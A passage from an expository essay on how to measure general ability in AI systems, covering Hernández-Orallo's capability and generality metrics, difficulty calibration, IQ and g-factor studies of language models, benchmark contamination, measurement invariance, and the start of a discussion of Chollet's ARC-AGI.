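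*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains why generality can't be measured by how evenly a system performs across many tasks. A system that fails every task performs perfectly evenly, so it would count as completely general. If evenness is measured by variance, it also depends on the size of the scores. An agent with scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 has four times the variance of one with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3, although its scores are only twice as high. If the tasks are pass or fail, the variance depends only on the average score and adds no information.

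Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure generality by giving each task a difficulty, *h*, and plotting the system's success rate at each difficulty, *ψ*(*h*). A fully general system succeeds at every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at all harder ones, so its curve drops from 100% to zero in a single step.

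Capability is the area under the curve:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

A system's capability can be measured as the area under the curve of its success rate plotted against task difficulty. For a fully general system, this area equals the difficulty at which the system stops succeeding. Capability can differ from the average score on a benchmark because the average depends on how many questions there are at each difficulty. If 90 of 100 questions are hard, the average mostly reflects the hard ones, whereas the area weights all parts of the difficulty scale equally.

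The next quantity is the first moment, which multiplies success at each difficulty by the difficulty itself:

*M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Dividing *M* by *Ψ* gives the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. For a system that solves everything up to *Ψ* and nothing above, this average is exactly half of *Ψ*, so 2*M* equals *Ψ*<sup>2</sup>. If the system has the same capability but misses some easy tasks and solves harder ones instead, 2*M* is larger than *Ψ*<sup>2</sup>. The spread is the square root of the difference, and generality is the reciprocal of the spread:

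*S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*<sup>2</sup>)

*Γ* = 1/*S*

Three imaginary models take a test whose questions are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. Each scores 60% on average, so each has a capability of 6.

A model that solves everything up to difficulty 6 has a first moment of 6<sup>2</sup>/2 = 18. Its spread is √(36 − 36) = 0, so its generality is infinite. A model that solves 60% of the tasks at every level has a first moment of 0.6 × 10<sup>2</sup>/2 = 30 and a spread of √(60 − 36), or about 4.9. A model that solves only the hardest 60% fails everything below difficulty 4. Its first moment is (10<sup>2</sup> − 4<sup>2</sup>)/2 = 42, and its spread is √(84 − 36), or about 6.9.

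| Tasks the model solves | Average score | Capability | First moment | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 6 | 60% | 6 | 18 | 0 | Infinite |
| 60% at every level | 60% | 6 | 30 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| Only the hardest 60% | 60% | 6 | 42 | 6.9 | 0.14 |

The same calculation distinguishes the dependable assistant from the patchier system that also scored 50 out of 100. If the 50 easy tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 5 and the 50 hard ones from 5 to 10, both systems have a capability of 5. The assistant solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, so its spread is 0. The patchier system solves 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so its spread is about 3.2.

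Spread has the same unit as difficulty, so its size depends on the test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also use a normalised measure of generality that ranges from −1 to +1. It is +1 for a system with no gaps, 0 for one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks.

High generality makes a system predictable. If a fully general model solves one task, it also solves every easier task, so a user who knows its capability knows which tasks to give it. The model that solves 60% of tasks at every level can solve a hard task and still fail an easier one. However, generality means little without capability, since the formula gives a spread of 0 even to a model that solves nothing.

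### Tests on people and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to a maze test that 496 people had taken. Each of the 23 mazes was a lattice with yellow dots, and people had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size, the density of dots and the number of steps.

The average normalised generality was 0.31. About 13% of participants scored below zero, meaning they did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. The researchers suggest that they may have used strategies that suited only some mazes, such as always heading for the nearest dots or staying near the middle. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. The group had no dominant *g* factor, but some individuals were still very general. A *g* factor describes a group, while capability and generality can describe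 a single person or program.

The letter-series study compared 48 people with 12 computer programs. The participants had to continue a sequence of letters or fill in a missing one. An easy series might begin a, b, c, a, and continue with b. The researchers calculated the difficulty of each series from Levin's *Kt*, which combines the length of a program that produces the series with the logarithm of its running time. Including the running time makes *Kt* computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, *K*.

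The difficulty scores matched human performance fairly well, even though they weren't based on any human results. The people had an average normalised generality of 0.45, and the more capable ones tended to be more general (a correlation of 0.36).

Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions, in which the letters move through the alphabet in regular steps. Their capabilities were high, between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most people. They could solve some difficult series with this kind of pattern but failed on simple series with a different kind. MagicHaskeller, a more flexible program that writes short programs to fit examples, was not built for letter series. It fell near the middle of the human group in both capability and generality.

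People don't always score higher on generality than programs. On a test in which people and simple learning programs had to find rewards by trial and error, the two groups had similar capability, but the programs were more general. A small set of questions can also mislead. In the letter-series study, a program that always answered "a" seemed quite general because a few of the easy series happened to have "a" as the answer.

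### Should generality replace intelligence?

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring a language model's generality rather than its intelligence. They argue that intelligence has no stable definition and that tests of it predict usefulness poorly. For example, the models that do best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a website where users choose between models' answers.

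Dhar and colleagues divide belief in intelligence into three assumptions. "Generality" means that a system should do well on many tasks, "stability" that a fixed set of tasks can represent its ability, and "realism" that some real property inside the system explains its success. They argue that evaluation needs only generality. They imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot only on handball and badminton, so it can't play polo. The second searches for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the sports make conflicting demands. The third trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds without assuming a fixed set of tasks or a hidden ability.

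The story is largely circular, since a robot that plays all three sports might well do so through a shared ability, such as good balance. But a more modest version of the argument is sound. Researchers can measure the range of tasks a model handles without first agreeing on why it can.

The paper's definitions of generality are less sound. It first defines generality as average performance across tasks, which would make the three imaginary models above equally general. It then rightly objects that an average can't distinguish a model that fails on trivial tasks from one that fails on the hardest. For this reason it introduces the reciprocal of spread as a direct measure of generality and credits the idea to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But its formula for spread is different:

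*S*<sup>2</sup> = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)<sup>2</sup> *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves, and the formula measures how far these tasks lie from that average. If a model solves everything up to difficulty *c* and nothing above, then *S*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>3</sup>/12. The spread therefore grows as the model becomes more capable, even though the model has no gaps below *c*.

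| Tasks the model solves | Spread with the original formula | Spread with the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Everything up to 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 60% at every level | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Only those from 4 to 10 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Only those from 9 to 10 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

With the new formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 6 ties with one that solves only the hardest 60%. The model that scores as most general in the table solves only a narrow band of very hard tasks, which is the opposite of what the measure is meant to reward. None of the paper's comparisons of real models uses the new formula, so returning to the original would fix the mistake without weakening the wider argument.

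Dhar and colleagues also offer a proof that testing a model on *n* tasks instead of one reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √*n*. An earlier step in the proof includes an error term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, but the final result omits it. The omitted error can be large. A million questions on each of five tasks would show almost exactly how good a model is at those five, but would give little evidence about a sixth. Adding new kinds of task therefore improves a test of generality more than adding questions of the same kind.

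### Who decides what is difficult?

The measures of capability and generality need a difficulty for every task, and the main objection to them is that whoever sets the difficulties also decides the result. In the extreme case, someone could take a model's results on a pass-or-fail test and label every task it solved easy and every task it failed hard. The model would then have a spread of 0, however strange its pattern of failures. This is similar to choosing a reference machine on which a do-nothing agent ranks near the top. Researchers can prevent it by fixing the difficulties in advance and using them for every model.

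Reasonable measures of difficulty can disagree about which program is most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species. By one measure, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. By another, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many steps to classify it. The most general program was a type of decision tree on the first measure and a support vector machine on the second, and the most capable program changed as well.

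The unit of difficulty can change which model counts as more general, even when the order of the tasks stays the same. Suppose one model solves only the tasks from difficulty 1 to 7, and another solves everything up to 5 and then only the tasks from 9 to 10. Both have a capability of 6, but their spreads are 3.5 and 2.8, so the second counts as more general because its spread is smaller. Squaring every difficulty keeps the tasks in the same order but changes the spreads to 9.8 and 46, which makes the first model the more general one. Researchers face a similar choice when they measure difficulty in minutes or in the logarithm of minutes. Only the finding that a model has no gaps at all is unaffected by such changes, because it depends only on the order of the tasks.

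One way to rank tasks by difficulty is to use the results of other systems, so that a task is difficult if most of them fail it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which estimates difficulty from the answers of language models, warns that the difficulties could shift as models change. This method replaces people with models as the comparison group, and a developer can alter that group by releasing ten versions of the same system.

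Researchers can also use people to measure task difficulty, as METR does for its time horizons. The human data then rank the tasks but don't set a score that the model has to reach. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human difficulty ratings this way to test whether newer models had improved at all difficulty levels or mainly on hard tasks. On METR's tasks, recent gains seem to come mostly from the longer ones. But a simple statistical model in which only overall ability rises produces nearly the same pattern, because earlier language models already solved most of the short tasks and left little room for improvement there.

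Meng and colleagues looked for a real change in the shape of the curve using LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming contest problems rated easy, medium or hard. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 had a success rate of about 25% on hard problems, compared with the 18% predicted from their other results. Their curves are higher overall and fall a little less steeply with difficulty. A single ability score would have missed the change in slope, though it is small and the evidence for it comes only from competitive programming.

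Calculating difficulty from the tasks themselves depends least on results from people or other models. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) does this with a successor to the letter-series test. One sequence lists Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The test includes a sequence only if no similarly simple rule gives a different answer. It would exclude a, b, b, c, c because the next letter could be c, if each letter appears once more than the one before, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice.

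A small language model serves as the reference machine. The difficulty of a sequence is the number of bits needed to describe its rule, given the terms already shown, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the language model needs to carry out the rule. Wording takes more bits when the language model assigns it a lower probability. Each extra bit roughly doubles the work of searching for the answer, so 10 extra bits make the search about a thousand times longer.

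Among 12 current language models, success fell as calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The method can also produce and check puzzles that no current model can solve, because it starts from the rule and generates the sequence. For the strongest of the 12 models, such puzzles spanned a range of about 190 bits. A test based on human scores has no comparable way to grade problems that are too hard for everyone.

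This method still depends partly on people, however, because the reference machine learned from human writing. A list of English kings, for example, has a short description because people have written so much about them. Hernández-Orallo considers this an advantage because it replaces an arbitrary machine with one that reflects shared human knowledge. But a language model trained on different texts could rank some puzzles differently.

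The correlation of −0.79 also partly answers the objection that the difficulty measure is arbitrary, because a poor measure would not predict which tasks models fail. But low generality can mean either that a system has real gaps or that the difficulty measure is wrong. In another study by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, ten rats had to recognise smells they had met before, and difficulty was the number of smells to remember. Most of the rats had low generality, perhaps because their memories were unreliable or because the number of smells had little effect on how hard the task was.

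Even with good difficulty scores, the result applies only to the tasks in the test. A benchmark of only hard questions can't reveal failures on easy ones, so the imaginary model that fails everything below difficulty 4 would look perfect on a test that starts at 4. Test makers often remove questions that everyone or no one can answer, because these don't help to rank people. They need to keep these questions to measure generality, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend a range from trivial to practically impossible. A test also can't include every conceivable problem with equal weight, because a known mathematical result shows that all systems would then do equally well on average.

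A test of general problem solving also has to compare difficulty across very different subjects, and it isn't obvious how hard a tax question is relative to a poem or a chess position. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks on 18 scales rather than one. The scales cover different demands, like those that Romero and colleagues used, and each has its own curve. A model's 18 ability scores don't depend on how other models perform, but the paper chose abilities that are "meaningful for humans". A model could therefore have no gaps on the 18 scales and still fail at kinds of problem that people have never thought to test.

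## Does a high score on a human test show general ability in a model?

IQ tests are the best-known attempt to measure general ability in people, and several websites now publish IQ scores for chatbots. One site, TrackingAI, gives language models an online puzzle test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on it, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. By April 2026, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro were tied for first place at 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). Another site, AI IQ, put the best model of May 2026, GPT-5.5, at about 136, VentureBeat (2026) reported.

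The average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation is usually 15, so only about one person in 740 would score 145 or higher. An employer who knew nothing else about such a person could reasonably expect them to learn a new job quickly. Whether a user can expect the same of a model with a similarly high score depends on why high scores predict quick learning in people.

### Why one test can reveal a lot about a person

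People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For example, people with strong verbal skills usually have better memories and spatial skills too. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the typical correlation between mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

Suppose that scores on two tests each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. People with an IQ of 145 on the first test, 45 points above average, will be about half as far above average on the second, at 122 or 123. Individual scores vary a lot, but about 96% of these people will still score above 100. Test scores also predict job performance, education and health, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

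These predictions rely on psychologists calibrating the test before they use it to score individuals. They write questions, give them to a sample of the people the test is for, check that the answers correlate as the theory predicts, and drop or rewrite questions that don't fit. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues stress in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) that this calibration holds only for the population that supplied the sample. For example, the SAT, a US college admissions test for teenagers, would be a poor measure of a six-year-old.

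The meaning of a professional exam score also depends on who takes the exam. The bar exam for US lawyers doesn't test whether candidates can take notes in a meeting or notice that a client is upset, because nearly everyone who can pass it can also do these things. GPT-4 ranked in the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, but people couldn't assume from its score that it had these everyday skills.

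### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, could account for the correlations between mental tests. In its simplest form, the idea is

*X*<sub>*i*</sub> = *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*g* + *e*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *X*<sub>*i*</sub> is a person's score on test *i*, *g* is the person's position on the general factor, and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is everything specific to that test, including luck. All scores are in standard deviations from the average. The number *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>, called the loading, gives the strength of the link between the test and the factor. If every test has a loading of 0.7, any two tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and *g* accounts for 49% of the variance, or differences, in people's scores. In human samples the share is typically 40–50%.

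The calculation summarises the correlations but doesn't explain them. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, which is the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity supposed to cause it. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers suggested it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. But the pattern could also arise without such a capacity. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, some of which any two tests share. Abilities may also strengthen each other, as when reading builds a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

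The general factor describes a group, so it can't measure how general one member's abilities are. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and no general factor, however many kinds of problem each person could solve. Conversely, a thousand pocket calculators that differed only in how many digits they could handle would have an extremely strong general factor, even though they could do only arithmetic. Those that handled more digits would do better at addition, multiplication and division alike.

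### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models like people taking a set of mental tests. They collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered everyday reasoning, mathematics, reading and subject knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than those usually found in people.

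Part of the difference comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 tests drew questions from MMLU, and the three tests of subject knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. None of the 12 tested spatial ability or short-term memory. Many were also far longer than a human test can be, which reduces the effect of luck and so raises correlations. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63, higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 between the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test, so narrow content and long tests probably don't explain the whole difference.

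These models had a strong general factor but were not very capable. They solved only 18% of the problems on average in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because the tests were too narrow. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

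Newer analyses have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI analysed a more varied set of benchmarks, including tests of video understanding and computer use.

| Sample | Models | Tests | Variance due to the main factor |
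|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical studies | – | Varied | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Krakauer and Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. This method gives higher percentages than factor analysis of the same data. For example, if five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, a general factor accounts for 50% of the variance and the first principal component accounts for 60%.

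The choice of tests can change the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to tests that leave out relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to cover the range of human abilities, and the right range for AI may be different.

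In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between legal skill and general reasoning. They gave six older models 1,000 bar exam questions and 240 logic and probability problems, and they report that ability in one area carried over to the other only to a limited extent. Six models are too few to establish this, because even a correlation of 0.8 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

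### Old and new models in one sample

Samples of models often cover several years of rapid progress, which inflates the correlations between tests. Suppose models from 2020 average 20% on each of two tests and models from 2025 average 80%. Within each year, scores on the two tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from both years, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9 because the newer models score much higher on both tests. A sample of toddlers and adults would show a similarly strong correlation between shoe size and vocabulary.

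Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI warns that these correlations may partly reflect the wide range of models in its data. The results for METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order.

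Krakauer corrected for this in the sample of 19 models. For each of the five benchmarks, he estimated the score expected from a model's release date and kept only the difference between that and the actual score. The main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. A model that scored higher than expected on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others. This is better evidence of a common factor than the original 90%.

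He also compared models from different periods on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, and the programming benchmark HumanEval. The main factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. The last group included models built to reason at length before answering. Krakauer thinks developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, then began to specialise.

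The 64% figure is almost no evidence of a decline. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how strong a factor could arise by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in 20 produced a share of at least 64%, and with four models this would happen even more often. He acknowledges that the last group is too small for a statistical test.

The earlier decline is also uncertain. The share fell from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that general progress can't explain this, because models within a period are close in age. But the first period lasted about twice as long as the second, so progress would have inflated the earlier share more.

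After removing the main factor, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off between abilities, and so as a further sign of specialisation. But removing the main factor produces negative correlations by itself, and with five equally related tests the average would be −0.25 even if no model specialised in anything. The individual correlations are more interesting than the average. For instance, MATH and the science benchmark GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond the main factor.

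### One ability, or many that improve together?

A common factor in models, as in people, could have more than one cause. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

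Some evidence fits the deep explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. Size and training data affect all of a model's abilities at once. But Sühr and colleagues point out that the factor may then measure little more than the computing power used in training, which isn't what most people mean by intelligence.

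Epoch AI found slight support for the contingent explanation in a second, much weaker component. Models that score high on it are good at tasks such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence. A better test would be to see whether scores on an unusual task that developers haven't trained for still follow the main factor.

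An IQ of 145 would be stronger evidence of a chatbot's general ability in a deep world, where a model can get better at Mensa's puzzles only by getting better in general. In a contingent world, a developer could raise the score by training the model on thousands of similar puzzles without improving its other abilities.

### Test questions in the training data

A language model may have seen a test's questions, and even the answers, beforehand, because models learn from huge collections of internet text, where many exams and benchmarks are freely available. Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP. A person who had memorised the answer key would also get a meaningless IQ score, but this is rare and examiners can guard against it.

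Even partial exposure to a test's answers can raise a model's score considerably. If a model can solve half of the questions without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a random 40% of the whole test, it scores 70% instead of 50%.

*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes how the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 solved all ten posted before 2021 and none of the ten posted after 2021, when its training data ended. The article also reports that OpenAI and Microsoft took the precaution of testing GPT-4 on medical exam questions from behind a paywall, but the model's training data could still have included very similar ones.

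The Mensa Norway test is public, so its questions could easily end up in training data. TrackingAI therefore also uses an offline test. According to the AI vendor Apertia, its questions were written independently and kept out of training data. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) analysed results from both kinds of test and found that scores rose steeply over time. Memorised answers can't easily explain a rise on the offline test.

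However, keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent training on the same type of puzzle. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet noted that developers can work out the general solution to a kind of IQ question themselves and build it into a program. Thomas Evans did this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program for geometric analogies. Its correct answers reflected Evans's understanding of the puzzles and were not evidence that it could do other tasks. A modern model can learn the general solution from examples, without a programmer writing it in.

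### Mistakes with different causes

A test score also supports different conclusions about people and models if they get questions right or wrong for different reasons. A person may do badly because of nerves, tiredness or boredom. The psychologist who tested ChatGPT for Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* noticed no anxiety, poor concentration or lack of effort. But models have had weaknesses that are rare in people. Ananya describes a study of 11 models in which changing the order of the answer options could affect their scores on tests like MMLU.

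Models can also answer correctly without the reasoning a question is meant to test. In one question from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A person works out that "it" is the roof by imagining the scene, but a model might choose the roof because texts mention repaired roofs more often than repaired trees. To test for such shortcuts, researchers altered the sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model. RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

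RoBERTa is far weaker than current models, so we can't judge their abilities from its failures. The example shows only that we can't tell from a correct answer how a model reached it. Researchers have to check the method separately, for instance by changing a question's wording or rules and seeing whether the model still succeeds.

Researchers can also check whether the same questions are hard for people and models. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) gave 25 people and several models sequences of symbols that followed an abstract pattern and had to be completed. Across the different patterns, the accuracy of two of the strongest models correlated with people's at about 0.7, while the correlation for another model was only 0.27. The two strong models may have solved the puzzles in a broadly human way, but a complicated pattern could also be hard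 for both people and models even if they use quite different methods.

### Does the test measure the same thing?

Some tasks make different demands on people and models. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults, and had clinical psychologists score the models' answers against human norms. In one part, Digit Span, a person hears a list of numbers once and repeats it from memory. A language model that receives the list as text still has it in its input when it answers, so its task is closer to copying. A perfect score would put the model at the top of the human scale for working memory without measuring anything like a person's working memory.

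Sühr and colleagues argue that models' IQ scores, exam results and personality profiles risk this kind of error. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse, so nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot was dead.

The formal requirement is measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same level of a trait should have the same chances of each score. Sühr and colleagues express the link between trait and score as

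*X*<sub>*i*</sub> = *α*<sub>*i*</sub> + *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*ξ* + *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *ξ* is the trait, *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the loading, *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is noise and *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is the starting level, which is higher for easier questions. If the loadings or starting levels differ between people and models, the same score can mean different things.

Test scores can correlate in the same way among models as among people even when the two groups have different average scores. Suppose people average 60% on abstract puzzles and 95% on questions about everyday objects, while models average 90% and 50%. In both groups, those who do better on the puzzles also do better on the everyday questions. A model with an excellent puzzle score will then probably beat other models on the everyday questions, but almost any person will beat it. A general factor among models therefore helps predict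 how models rank against each other, but it can't show that a model with an IQ of 145 will match a person with the same IQ at anything else.

Sühr and colleagues tested for invariance with a personality questionnaire. One item asks respondents how much they agree that they are someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the differences in their answers. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and treated each run as a separate respondent. The item's loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6% of the differences in answers between runs.

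This is good evidence against giving GPT-4 a personality score, but weak evidence about IQ tests. Unlike IQ puzzles, personality items have no correct answers. Repeated runs of one model also differ mainly because of randomness in its output, so they are a poor substitute for a population of different models. The researchers had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. For IQ tests, the argument is mainly that anyone who interprets a chatbot's score as human-like intelligence should first show that the test works the same way for chatbots as for people.

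Sühr and colleagues want to replace human tests with tests designed and calibrated for AI, which would measure traits that actually distinguish models. They admit that researchers still have to settle basic questions, such as whether a model counts as one individual or a whole population, and what a representative sample of models is. Researchers would also need methods that keep up as models change.

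Existing AI benchmarks are open to the same criticism. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, a ten-point gain in law raises the total nearly six times as much as the same gain in chemistry, though nobody has shown that law is the better sign of general ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review in which only 53% of benchmark papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

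### The case for keeping human tests

The main reply to Sühr and colleagues is that human tests remain informative if the questions are new and varied. A model can't rely on memorised answers when the questions are new, and it is harder to succeed with a single trick when they vary. If a model solves many unfamiliar puzzles of different kinds, it can solve puzzles, regardless of how it does so or what the ability is called.

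The psychologist Taylor Webb and his colleagues took this approach with GPT-3. They wrote new puzzles that GPT-3 couldn't have seen, based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common part of IQ tests in which people work out the rule behind an arrangement of shapes. The new puzzles used numbers to represent shape, colour and position. GPT-3 did better than a group of undergraduates on some of the reasoning tests. This result was hard to dismiss as memory, and GPT-3 had no special training for such puzzles.

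The same research also showed why variety in tests matters. GPT-3 read a story in which a genie moves jewels between two bottles, then had to say how to move gumballs between two bowls using objects such as a cardboard tube. It mostly proposed elaborate plans that couldn't work, although Webb says children solve the problem easily. Heaven also reports the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's objection that using numbers removes the visual part of Raven's puzzles, so solving the numerical version isn't the same as solving the original. An IQ based on the numerical puzzles alone would have overstated how closely GPT-3 resembled the students.

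The two sides disagree less than the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper suggests. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can give valuable insight into what models can do. They object to treating the score as a measure of a human trait. On that view, a new and varied IQ test could show that a chatbot solves more reasoning puzzles than 99% of people, but not that it has the general intelligence people have.

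Better tests could settle part of the dispute. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* used results from 591 models to cut three long benchmarks to about 60 questions each, short enough for people to take too. Test makers could also produce several equivalent versions and replace one when its questions leak. If enough people and models took the same varied tests, researchers could estimate the loadings and starting levels for each group and see where these differ. They would still have to choose the models carefully, because many of the thousands available are variations on a few originals.

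## Can models solve kinds of problem they have not met before?

New questions stop a model from reciting memorised answers, but its developer can still train it on thousands of similar ones. François Chollet, who raised this problem for IQ puzzles, based a definition of intelligence on it in 2019. He also designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests how well people and machines cope with something new. The best models scored under 1% on the third version of the test in March 2026, and one reached 100% in November.

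### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet separates skill, or how well a system does a task, from intelligence, the process by which it acquires skills. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge into a system from the start (priors) or giving it a huge amount of practice (experience). For example, a program that looks up the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses never loses, but it has learned nothing and would fail on a larger board.

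Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out its weights, his formula averages this ratio over the tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when a task differs greatly from anything the system has prepared for. Suppose two people who have never played cards reach the same standard at a card game, one after 5 rounds and the other after 500. The first is more intelligent by this measure, although both are now equally skilled.

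The formula uses program lengths, much like Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Its puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as knowing that objects persist and can collide, and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. Each puzzle is meant to be new to everyone. If solvers have the same priors and almost no relevant experience, differences in their scores should mostly reflect how efficiently they learn.

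Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks general AI should be compared with people, because any measure of intelligence is tied to some range of tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical objection that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Researchers can check this by giving models that do well on ARC-AGI a quite different kind of new problem.

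### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed outline with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and use it to produce the whole result for a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

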